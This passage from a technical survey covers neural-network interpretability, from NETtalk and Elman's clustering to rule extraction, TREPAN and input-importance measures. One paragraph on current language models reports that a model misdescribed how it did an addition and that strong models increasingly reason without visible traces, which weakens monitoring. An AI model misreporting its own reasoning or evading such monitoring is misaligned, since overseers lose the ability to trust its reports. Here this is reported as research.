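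Below the main division, the two analyses of NETtalk reached nearly opposite results. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound, while Rosenberg found vowels grouped by sound and consonants by their typical letter. The networks had different outputs, which may explain some of this. But the analysts also sorted the records differently, one analysis by pairs of letter and sound and the other by sound alone, and used different measures of distance. The lower branches of either tree are therefore not a reliable description of how NETtalk worked.

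### The analyst's categories

Elman (1990) applied cluster analysis to a network that read words one at a time and predicted the next. It had 31 inputs, 31 outputs and 150 hidden units, plus 150 context units that served as memory by holding a copy of the previous hidden pattern. The training text was 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", built from 29 words. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that "woman" was a noun or "smash" a verb.

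The next word is never certain, so Elman compared the network's outputs with the actual frequencies of the words that could follow, and they matched closely. Elman then stopped training, recorded the hidden pattern at each of the 27,354 words in the text, averaged the patterns for each word and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree divided into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they took a direct object, and the nouns divided into living and non-living things, with people separate from animals and food separate from breakable objects.

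Nobody had told the network about these categories, and the distance calculation did not use them, so the clusters are good evidence that the hidden patterns carried the information. They are weaker evidence that the network had the categories in the sense the labels suggest, because clustering produces a tree from any set of patterns, including random ones, and a person names the branches. Elman acknowledged that the network had no access to what the words meant. It had learned which words occur in similar places, and "living thing" is an English speaker's name for one such group.

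Averaging can also mislead. A colleague, Tony Plate, warned Elman that the hidden pattern depends heavily on the preceding words. Nouns of the same kind follow similar words, so their averages could be similar even if the network had learned nothing. Elman checked by clustering all the individual patterns without averaging. Every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch, and the tree above the level of words was the same as the one built from averages.

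In another test, Elman gave the network a new text in which "man" was replaced throughout with "zog", a word not in its training data. With no further training, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had learned nothing about the new word's input unit, so the position must have come from the surrounding words. The result shows that the hidden patterns held a lot of information about context, but this is the effect Plate had described, so it adds little to the case for learned categories.

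Averaging can also hide things. If one of NETtalk's hidden units had tracked word length, averaging its activity by letter and sound would have mixed long words with short ones and hidden the difference. An analyst who sorts by familiar categories can learn how a network arranges them, but may miss other things it encodes.

### Directions instead of units

Elman's next network read longer sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who mary chases feed cats". To get the main verb right, it had to keep track of whether the first noun was singular or plural across the clause in between. Elman explained in 1991 that clustering was not well suited to studying this, because it shows which patterns are similar but not how the network moves from one to the next as it reads.

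The alternative was principal component analysis. Each hidden pattern in this network was a list of 70 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 70 dimensions. The method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, called the first principal component, then the direction at right angles to it that covers the most remaining spread, and so on. Suppose two hidden units give the patterns (0.2, 0.3), (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.9). These points lie on a line, so one number, the position along the line, is enough to describe each of them. A component can combine many units, which suits a distributed representation.

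Elman ran pairs of sentences through the trained network and plotted each pattern's position along one component at a time. The second component was important for representing whether the main subject was singular or plural. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the positions differed from the first word, stayed apart through "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb, after which the distinction no longer mattered. Neither sentence had been in the training text.

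This timing is better evidence than a cluster, because the difference lasts as long as the task needs it and then disappears. Still, Elman chose which of 70 components to plot, and one plot of relative clauses used the first and the eleventh. A component ranks high if the patterns vary a lot along it, even if the network relies on it little. Elman also noted that the components are straight lines through the space, whereas later processing may combine them in ways that a straight line cannot capture.

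The invented example in the previous section showed that a pattern can carry information the network does not use, and the same study suggests that this happens in practice. In a sentence with two relative clauses, one inside the other, the hidden patterns for the two clauses differed, although the network could have predicted the next word just as well by treating them alike. Elman cites similar results from other researchers, whose network recorded how it had reached a state even though the task required only the state.

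### Removing units

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, joked that if you open up a network, as with a brain, all you see is "a big pile of goo". They wanted to know what each unit contributed, and their measure of a unit's relevance was simple:

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

If removing a hidden unit sharply raises the error, the network was using it. The size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor substitute for this test. Large effects can cancel each other, the receiving units may already be so strongly on or off that further input hardly matters, and a unit whose activity never changes could be replaced by a constant.

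One of their examples had four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Input A alone was enough to get every case right. The trained weights nevertheless followed the correlations: on average over 100 runs they were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. A weight diagram would suggest that the network drew on A, B and C. Removal gave a relevance of 5.36 for A and close to zero for the other three. (The same idea underlies some of the later measures of input importance.)

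In another example, the output should come on when inputs A and B are both on (the rule) and also when all four inputs are off (the exception). Training produced one hidden unit for each. Mozer and Smolensky's estimate of relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Without the exception unit, the network would still be right in 15 of the 16 cases, and a person could describe it in one sentence. But the sixteenth case might be the one that matters to a safety engineer, so a unit with low average relevance isn't necessarily one to ignore.

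Removing hidden units one at a time can miss units that matter. Suppose an output comes on when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5, and both hidden units are at 1. Removing either leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays on and the test would find both units irrelevant, although removing both turns the output off. Mozer and Smolensky often found that a network still met their standard after losing a hidden unit, with no retraining. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight similarly had little effect on NETtalk. To be thorough, an analyst would have to remove units in combination, and with 80 units there are already 3,160 pairs.

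Removing a unit also does not show what it stands for. To learn that, the analyst needs the test that the previous section applied to snow and wolves. In Elman's second network, one could shift the hidden pattern along the second component from "singular" to "plural" midway through the relative clause. If the network then predicted a plural main verb and its other predictions did not change, the label would describe something the network used. Such tests have become central to work on current models.

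### Current language models

Many units in language models respond to a mix of things, as most hidden units in NETtalk did, but the mix is wider. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is probably because a model has far more things to record than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows that small networks can deal with such a shortage by letting concepts share units, provided the concepts rarely occur together.

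Three concepts can share two units if their patterns of activity are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, a later unit multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, this gives 1 for the first and −0.5 for the other two, so a threshold at 0 identifies it correctly. If all three are present, their patterns add up to (0, 0) and none can be detected. The arrangement works because all three seldom occur together. But the first unit takes part in all three concepts, so you can't tell which are present by looking at it alone.

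A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this sharing. It takes a recorded pattern of hidden activity, x, converts it into activity on a much larger set of units, f, and from these rebuilds the original as closely as it can, giving x̂. In a common version, training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term is the error in rebuilding x and the second penalises activity on the new units, none of which can be negative. The constant λ sets the balance. The penalty keeps most of the new units at zero, so each pattern becomes a combination of a few "features". Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or legal language. People still have to supply the labels, usually by looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so the old problem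 of the analyst's categories remains.

Features show what a model represents, but not how it uses them to reach an answer. To study that process, researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on the way to a single answer. They first build a stand-in for the model that computes with readable features, then run one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones, and discard the weak links. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a step for "Texas" between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features inside the model with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", a kind of evidence the early cluster diagrams lacked.

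Such successes cover a limited part of what the models do. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the best stand-in chose the same next word as the original model in about half of cases. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained small models with most of their weights at zero to make them easier to trace, but reported that large parts of even these models' computation remained uninterpreted.

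Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A much simpler classifier, trained on the raw hidden activity, did better on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data but different random starting weights, and found that only about 30 per cent of the features were shared. Analyses of different NETtalk networks came out much the same, but here analyses of a single network differed, so a list of features can't be treated as an inventory of what the model contains.

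Unlike the early networks, current models can also write out their reasoning in ordinary language. This is much easier to read than hidden activity, but it may not show what drives the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) links this ability closely to improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Written reasoning is still useful evidence, and the institute says that other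 methods cannot yet fully replace it.

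## Extracting rules from a trained network

The networks of the 1990s gave only a number or a category, so anyone who wanted reasons for an answer had to derive them from the network. The main technique was rule extraction, the derivation of readable rules or a decision tree that imitates a trained network. Success would have let people check a network one rule at a time, as they already could with an expert system. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the idea to a routine that Gallant published in 1988 for a simple network. More than a dozen competing methods existed by the mid-1990s.

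### The 1995 taxonomy

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorts the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. A decompositional method derives rules for every hidden and output unit from the weights on its incoming connections, then combines them into rules that mention only the network's inputs and outputs. A pedagogical method ignores the weights and looks for rules that fit the outputs the network produces for the inputs it is given. An eclectic method combines the two approaches. DEDEC, for example, uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance and then learns rules from the important ones.

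The survey also set out four criteria for judging the extracted rules. Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules get right. Fidelity is the share on which the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is right. Rules are consistent if retraining the network leads to rules that classify new cases the same way. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules, which researchers usually estimated by counting rules and conditions.

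Safety engineers later borrowed this taxonomy. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended it to recurrent networks, which, like Elman's, carry hidden activity from one step to the next. Researchers extracted finite automata from these networks. A finite automaton is a list of states with rules for moving between them. To extract one, the analyst groups similar hidden patterns, treats each group as a state and records which input leads from one state to another. For example, a network that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s should yield two states, with a 1 switching between them and a 0 changing nothing.

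### Reading the weights of one unit

Suppose a unit has four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 3. Any two of a, b and c contribute at least 3.9, so the unit fires. One of them alone contributes at most 2.1, or 2.2 with d, so the unit stays off. The unit therefore fires exactly when at least two of a, b and c are "yes", regardless of d.

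Many early methods could write only plain conjunctions, in which every condition must hold. A unit that is on when at least two of a, b and c are on then needs three rules: "a and b", "a and c", and "b and c". Three rules are still readable, but "at least 10 of 20" needs one for every choice of 10 inputs out of 20, or 184,756 rules. None of them is redundant, because when exactly ten inputs are on, only the rule for those ten applies.

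Finding the rules also takes a lot of computation. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, points out that n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ conjunctions, since each input can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent. With 20 inputs, that is about 3.5 billion. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows which form of the input can help turn the unit on, which reduces the number to 2ⁿ, or about a million. Early programs made the search manageable by limiting how many conditions a rule could have, so they missed any rule that needed more.

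### M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, avoided the explosion by searching directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". They worked with networks that did not start from random weights. A program called KBANN first translated a set of imperfect rules from the biology literature into a network, so that each main hidden unit began with a known meaning. Training on examples then corrected the network, and the last step was to get the corrected rules back out:

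1. Group the incoming weights of each unit that have similar values.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Discard any group that cannot affect whether the unit turns on, or that never does so in a way that matters on the training examples.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have changed when each unit turns on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
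6. Where possible, simplify this to "at least M of N".

In one example, a unit has three incoming weights averaging 6.1 and four averaging 1.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large weights add up to 12.2. The threshold lies between these sums, so the small weights never affect whether the unit turns on, and the rule is "at least two of the three inputs with large weights". Another unit is on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. The last step of the extraction turns this into three rules: two of the first group, or one of the first group and two of the second, or all of X, Y and Z.

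The second test in step 3 discards a group of weights that made no difference in training, even though the group might matter for a rare combination of inputs missing from the training examples.

Towell and Shavlik tried the method on two problems in genetics. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Each of the 106 examples, half of them promoters, gave the letters at 57 positions, which the network received as 228 yes-or-no inputs. The original rules from the literature recognised none of the promoters. The other problem was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts out surplus DNA on the way to making a protein.

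On both problems, the extracted rules were about as accurate on new examples as the networks. On promoters, they were significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method compared. There were also fewer of them than there were rules from the literature, with about as many conditions in total. A rival method based on plain conjunctions produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and was less accurate.

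Fidelity, measured on the training examples, was 99 per cent for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions. The rules agreed with the network 98 and 95 per cent of the time when it was right, but only 10 and 31 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The networks made few mistakes on their training examples, so the second pair of figures rests on few cases. Still, if an engineer wanted to know why the network had made a particular mistake, the rules would usually not have reproduced it.

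### TREPAN: querying the network

The M-of-N method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or fully off and that training does not change what the units stand for. Both assumptions are reasonable for a network built from rules. Craven notes that in ordinary networks, hidden units often take intermediate values, and no single unit has a clear meaning when the representation is distributed.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree from a trained network without examining its weights. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle, a source that classifies any case submitted to it, and builds the tree from its answers. Each internal node of the tree is a test, each branch an outcome and each leaf a final classification. Because TREPAN needs only the network's answers, it works with any architecture.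 Craven later applied it to groups of twenty networks that jointly diagnosed faults in telephone lines.

TREPAN first replaces the true classification of each training example with the network's, even where the network is wrong. It then chooses a test for each node. Ordinary tree-building programs have less data for choosing tests lower in the tree. If 303 patients divide evenly at four levels of tests, only about 19 remain in each group at the bottom. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test, inventing more when it has too few. It draws a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, and each invented case must satisfy every test on the path to the node. If the path leads through "female" and "no chest pain during exercise", every invented patient meets both conditions. The network then classifies the invented cases.

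Sampling each feature independently can produce patients who could not exist, and the tree may then describe how the network treats those patients. Craven reports evidence that this sampling was inadequate for the telephone faults, where the features depended on one another.

The tree grows from the most promising node first. TREPAN gives each node n the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

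where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40 per cent of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, scores 0.04. One that only 10 per cent reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. This puts each new test where it could correct the most disagreements.

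The tests can be M-of-N rules. TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries adding others, keeping M the same or raising it by one. A node becomes a leaf when the sampled cases give 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the cases reaching it belong to one class. By a formula in Craven's thesis, 52 sampled cases are enough if they all belong to the same class. A leaf marked "healthy" may therefore cover some patients whom the network would classify as ill. The tree also stops growing at 15 tests, the number in a full tree four levels deep.

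Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with two programs that learned trees directly from the data. C4.5, then a standard program, tests one feature at a time, and ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N tests. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients, recognise promoters in 468 DNA sequences, find protein-coding regions in 20,000 sequences, and identify the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes.

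| Task | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those learned directly from the data on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all except promoters. The form of the tests in the trees cannot explain this, because ID2-of-3 used the same form. More likely, the network had found regularities that the other programs missed, and TREPAN could query it as often as necessary.

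### The patients on whom tree and network disagree

A fidelity of 94.1 per cent on heart disease means that the tree and the network disagreed about 5.9 per cent of patients, or roughly 18 of the 303. There were only two possible diagnoses, so one of the two was right whenever they disagreed. The network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate overall, or about 8 patients. It must therefore have been right in about 13 of the 18 disagreements, and the tree in about 5.

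For these 18 patients, the tree explains a diagnosis that the network did not make. A clinic could run both programs and withhold the tree's explanation whenever the diagnoses differ, but it would then have no explanation for these patients, including about 13 whom the network diagnosed correctly on some basis that the tree had not captured.

Agreement on the other 285 patients doesn't prove that the network reached its answers in the same way as the tree. The two hand-made exclusive-or networks in the first section give the same outputs from different hidden codes, and TREPAN could produce the same tree for both. The tree summarises the network's behaviour, but the mechanism remains unknown. The summary is still useful for identifying which patients the network tends to get wrong, because the tree made the same mistake on all but about 5 of the about 47 patients the network misdiagnosed.

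A tree can also reveal something worth investigating. Craven's thesis prints one from the heart-disease task, grown with a higher limit of 31 tests. Its first test classifies a patient as healthy if at least four of ten conditions hold. Most are what a doctor would expect, such as a normal exercise test or no chest pain during exercise, but one is a fasting blood sugar above 120 milligrams per decilitre. High blood sugar is a common sign of diabetes and a strange reason to think that someone's heart is healthy. The network may have picked up a quirk of these 303 patients, or TREPAN may have added the condition without much support from the network. The tree alone cannot show which, but an engineer could find out by changing only the blood sugar in many records and watching the network's output, a simple form of sensitivity analysis.

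### Does a small tree mean an understandable one?

That first test also shows how hard it is to measure comprehensibility. There are 210 ways to choose four conditions out of ten, but only 155 are possible, because the ten include two pairs whose members require different values of the same feature. The test is easy to apply to a patient, since one only has to count the conditions met, but it is much harder to keep in mind what kinds of patient pass it.

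Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that comprehensibility was "problematic to measure" and used the size of the tree instead. They measured size in two ways, by the number of tests and by the number of conditions in all the tests together, and the two often give opposite results:

| Task | C4.5 tests | TREPAN tests | C4.5 conditions | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
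| Promoters | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees have fewer tests on all four tasks but more conditions on every task except protein coding, where its tree is clearly smaller by both measures. Craven defends size as a stand-in for how easy a tree is to understand by citing psychological studies in which people preferred simple concepts. That is plausible when one tree is ten times the size of another, but the studies are little help in judging whether a doctor would find 12 complicated tests easier than 18 simple ones. A more direct measure would be to give doctors the tree and see how well they could predict the network's answers.

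### Fidelity against accuracy

Researchers usually tried to achieve both high fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou argues that this is sometimes impossible. When the network misclassifies a case, rules can't both match its output and classify the case correctly. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, so more accurate rules must differ from it somewhere.

Zhou thought the field had confused two purposes. One is to obtain a good, readable classifier, using the network only as a means of finding it. Fidelity to the network then doesn't matter, and the rules may correct its mistakes. The other is to understand the network itself. For that purpose accuracy doesn't matter, and rules that outperform the network are undesirable because they don't show how it works.

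Towell and Shavlik's method succeeded for the first purpose, because they wanted to improve a set of biological rules and did so. For the second purpose, their figures on the network's mistakes show a serious weakness. The distinction also matters for responsibility. If a hospital uses the extracted rules and retires the network, its staff can read the whole system they answer for. If it keeps using the network and files the rules as an explanation, the staff answer for a system that the rules describe only approximately.

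### Proving that a rule holds

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents validity interval analysis, a method that can sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions, which sampling cannot do. The method assumes that the rule is false and tries to derive a contradiction.

Suppose a unit has inputs a, b, c and d with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 3. To check the rule "if a and b are on, the unit fires", the analyst sets a and b to 1 and lets c and d take any value from 0 to 1. The weighted sum then lies between 4.0 and 6.1, which is always above 3. This proves the rule for every value of c and d in that range, including values that nobody has tested.

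With hidden units, calculating forwards from the inputs may not be enough to confirm a rule. Suppose an input x can take any value from 0 to 1, h1 equals x, h2 equals 1 − x, and the output fires when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5. The sum is always 1, so the output always fires. But considering each hidden unit separately shows only that it lies between 0 and 1, which would allow a sum anywhere from 0 to 2. Gallant's earlier method, which worked only forwards, could not have confirmed that the output always fires.

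Thrun's method also works backwards. If the output did not fire, h1 + h2 would be at most 0.5, so neither hidden unit could exceed 0.5. For h1 this means that x is at most 0.5, and for h2 that x is at least 0.5. So x is exactly 0.5, both hidden units are at 0.5 and their sum is 1, which contradicts the assumption. In larger networks, linear programming narrows the ranges one layer at a time, in both directions, until one of them becomes empty or no further narrowing is possible. An empty range proves the rule. Otherwise, the rule may be false, or it may be true but the method cannot prove it, because treating the layers separately loses information.

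Thrun tested this on a network that predicted where the tip of a robot arm would be, given the angles of its five joints. Some positions were unsafe because the arm would hit the table. The program started from single positions and widened each into the largest range for which it could prove a rule. One resulting rule was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, whatever the angles of the other three. That rule alone covered 17.1 per cent of all positions.

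| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Most of the uncovered positions were near the boundary between safe and unsafe, with the tip close to the table, where an operator would most want a guarantee. The proofs also apply only to the network, so if it had learned the arm's geometry slightly wrong, a proved rule could still send the arm into the table.

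In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, an overview of the period's techniques, Duch describes the method's output as "numerous rules, too specific". Thrun also doubted that anyone would find a way to turn every network into a compact and accurate set of rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

### How hard extraction is

Theory gave some support to this pessimism. Zhou reports that Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, as is learning the rules directly from the data. No known method for an NP-hard problem avoids explosive growth in running time on the worst cases. Golea also worked with Tickle on the 1998 survey, which called for a consistent theory of what had been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

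Even checking whether a network follows a given rule can be hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a common modern type that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A single input that breaks a false rule refutes it, but a true rule may have no short proof.

The argument translates a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "p or q or not r". Wurm shows how to build a network whose output reaches 1 for some input if the puzzle has a solution and otherwise stays below 1. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check every such rule would therefore solve these puzzles quickly too, and nobody knows a fast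 way to do that. Wurm also shows that it is at least as hard to check whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines an answer for every input.

Thrun's method verified extracted rules thirty years before Wurm wrote that nobody had attempted it. Wurm's new contribution is the analysis of how hard verification is in general. Such results concern the worst case, so a program may still check a particular rule on a particular network quickly, as Thrun's often did. But they mean that an engineer can't count on this, and that a rule which has survived thousands of random tests may still have exceptions.

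### Why the methods did not reach deep networks

In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers dating back to 1988. Many appeared in the 1990s and few in the years that followed, but interest has revived recently. Most of the 81 methods they found suit only shallow networks, those with very few layers.

One reason is that the number of rules multiplies when a program combines them across layers. Suppose that three alternative rules describe each unit, each with three conditions on the units in the layer below. In a network with two hidden layers, three rules then describe the output in terms of the upper hidden layer. Replacing each condition with the rules for that unit gives up to 81 rules of nine conditions in terms of the lower hidden layer, and repeating this gives up to 1,594,323 rules of 27 conditions in terms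 of the inputs. Programs can remove duplicates and contradictions, but the number still grows steeply. DeepRED, a method for networks with many layers, fits a decision tree to each unit and merges the results, and its running time can grow exponentially with depth. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a later method, ECLAIRE, which its designers developed to overcome this exponential growth.

Craven had identified the underlying trade-off in 1996. Methods that worked on almost any network, such as Thrun's, were slow and produced overly specific rules. Fast methods made assumptions that most networks did not meet. Some researchers responded by changing the training, for example by pushing the weights towards a few fixed values or removing most of the connections. Craven objected that this dodges the problem, because a network trained under such restrictions may learn something different from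 the one that performed best. (It also invites the question of why one should not use a readable model from the start.)

TREPAN avoids the problem of depth because it doesn't use the network's layers, but it depends on inputs that mean something to a person. A doctor can consider a condition such as "no chest pain during exercise". In a network that classifies photographs, the equivalent condition would be about the brightness of one pixel, and a reader could learn nothing from a tree of such conditions even if it matched the network perfectly. A useful rule would have to refer to things like fur or snow, which somebody would first have to find in the hidden units.

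Recent work on language models follows roughly that order, finding readable features first and then the links between them. The best stand-in model in *Circuit Tracing* chose the same next word as the original model about 50 per cent of the time. TREPAN's fidelity was 94 per cent, but it had only two diagnoses to choose from, so random guessing would have matched the network half the time. A language model chooses among many thousands of possible words, so matching half its choices is a considerable achievement. In the other half of cases, though, the stand-in does not give the answer it is supposed to explain.

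## Measuring which inputs matter

Engineers often want something simpler than a set of rules. If a network rejects a loan application, they may only need to know whether the applicant's income or postcode made the difference. A second family of techniques scores and ranks the inputs. Some of these methods change the inputs and observe the output, so, like TREPAN, they need no access to the weights. Others calculate the scores from the weights alone.

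### Changing one input at a time

The partial derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output y changes as input xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. For a network with one hidden layer and S-shaped units throughout, it is

∂y/∂xᵢ = y(1 − y) Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, hⱼ is that unit's activity and vⱼ is its weight to the output. The derivative differs from case to case, so a ranking for the whole network needs an average over many cases. Analysts often average the squares, because positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel.

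Input perturbation gives a similar number without calculus. The analyst raises one input by a small amount δ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the outputs:

[y(xᵢ + δ) − y(xᵢ − δ)] / 2δ

Klimasauskas, in *NEURAL NETS TELL WHY*, a 1991 magazine article for programmers, shows how to measure which inputs matter, using an invented loan applicant. The network's output is 0.3, and anything below 0.5 means refusal. With 10 per cent more income the output would be 0.60, and with 10 per cent less it would be 0.15. The output therefore changes by an average of (0.60 − 0.15) / 20, or 0.0225, for each 1 per cent change in income, and this is the sensitivity. Cutting expenses by 10 per cent would give 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting would give 0.31. Raising income increases the output most, so the main reason for the refusal was low income.

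Both measures give different results for different cases. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so every input looks unimportant when the network's output is close to 0 or 1. Klimasauskas saw the same effect in a small trained network, whose output was most sensitive near the border between two answers. The article suggests making the change to an input larger until the output changes. It also notes that for another applicant, the most important factor might be whether they rent or own.

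A perturbation can also cover the whole data set. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) randomises the inputs one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the network's predictive ability.

### Reading importance off the weights

In 1991 Garson proposed a measure that needs only the weights. It works out each input's share of the weight entering each hidden unit, then averages the shares over all m hidden units:

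Gᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ vⱼ| )

In this form vⱼ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as any other. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a chemistry study that tried several such measures, lists this as a drawback of the original and uses a modified version that accounts for the output weights.

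The connection-weight product is simpler and keeps the signs:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

The signs of the weights can change the result completely. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and two linear hidden units, which output their weighted sums unchanged. Unit 1 has weights of 3 for A and 1 for B. Unit 2 has weights of −3 for A and 1 for B. Both units connect to the output with a weight of 2.

| Input | Through unit 1 | Through unit 2 | Sum with signs | Sum without signs |
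|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | −3 × 2 = −6 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 | 4 |

Input A has three quarters of the weight entering each hidden unit, so Garson's measure gives A 75 per cent and B 25 per cent. But the output is 2(3A + B) + 2(−3A + B) = 4B, which doesn't depend on A. The connection-weight products, 0 for A and 4 for B, are exactly right.

Garson's procedure goes wrong by taking absolute values. If the signs are kept and the rest of the procedure is unchanged, A's shares become 75 per cent and −75 per cent, which cancel, while B's two shares of 25 per cent add up. Kingston, Maier and Lambert make the same criticism in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. They argue that when an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, its importance should shrink, but Garson's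 measure increases it.

Absolute values are still useful for ruling inputs out. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) proves that a product of absolute weights, modelled on Garson's, sets an upper limit on how strongly a hidden unit can affect the output. The same reasoning applies to inputs, so in the example, changing A by 1 could never change the output by more than 12. An engineer can safely ignore an input whose limit is close to zero, but a high limit doesn't show that the input matters.

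The connection-weight product also has a serious weakness. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out that it ignores the activation functions, the curves or thresholds that turn a unit's sum into its output. The two hand-made exclusive-or networks in the first section show how misleading this can be. In network B, x1 has weights of 1 and −1 to the hidden units, and both units connect to the output with a weight of 1, so the product for x1 is 1 − 1 = 0. The product for x2 is also zero, as are both products in network A. Yet flipping either input always changes the answer. Garson's measure gives each input 50 per cent, which is more sensible here.

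### The Olden studies

With real data, nobody knows which inputs ought to matter, so it is hard to tell which measure is best. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, raised this objection to a 2003 study that had compared eight methods on a single ecological dataset. They generated artificial data with relationships they had set themselves, and checked how closely each method's ranking of the inputs matched the true ranking.

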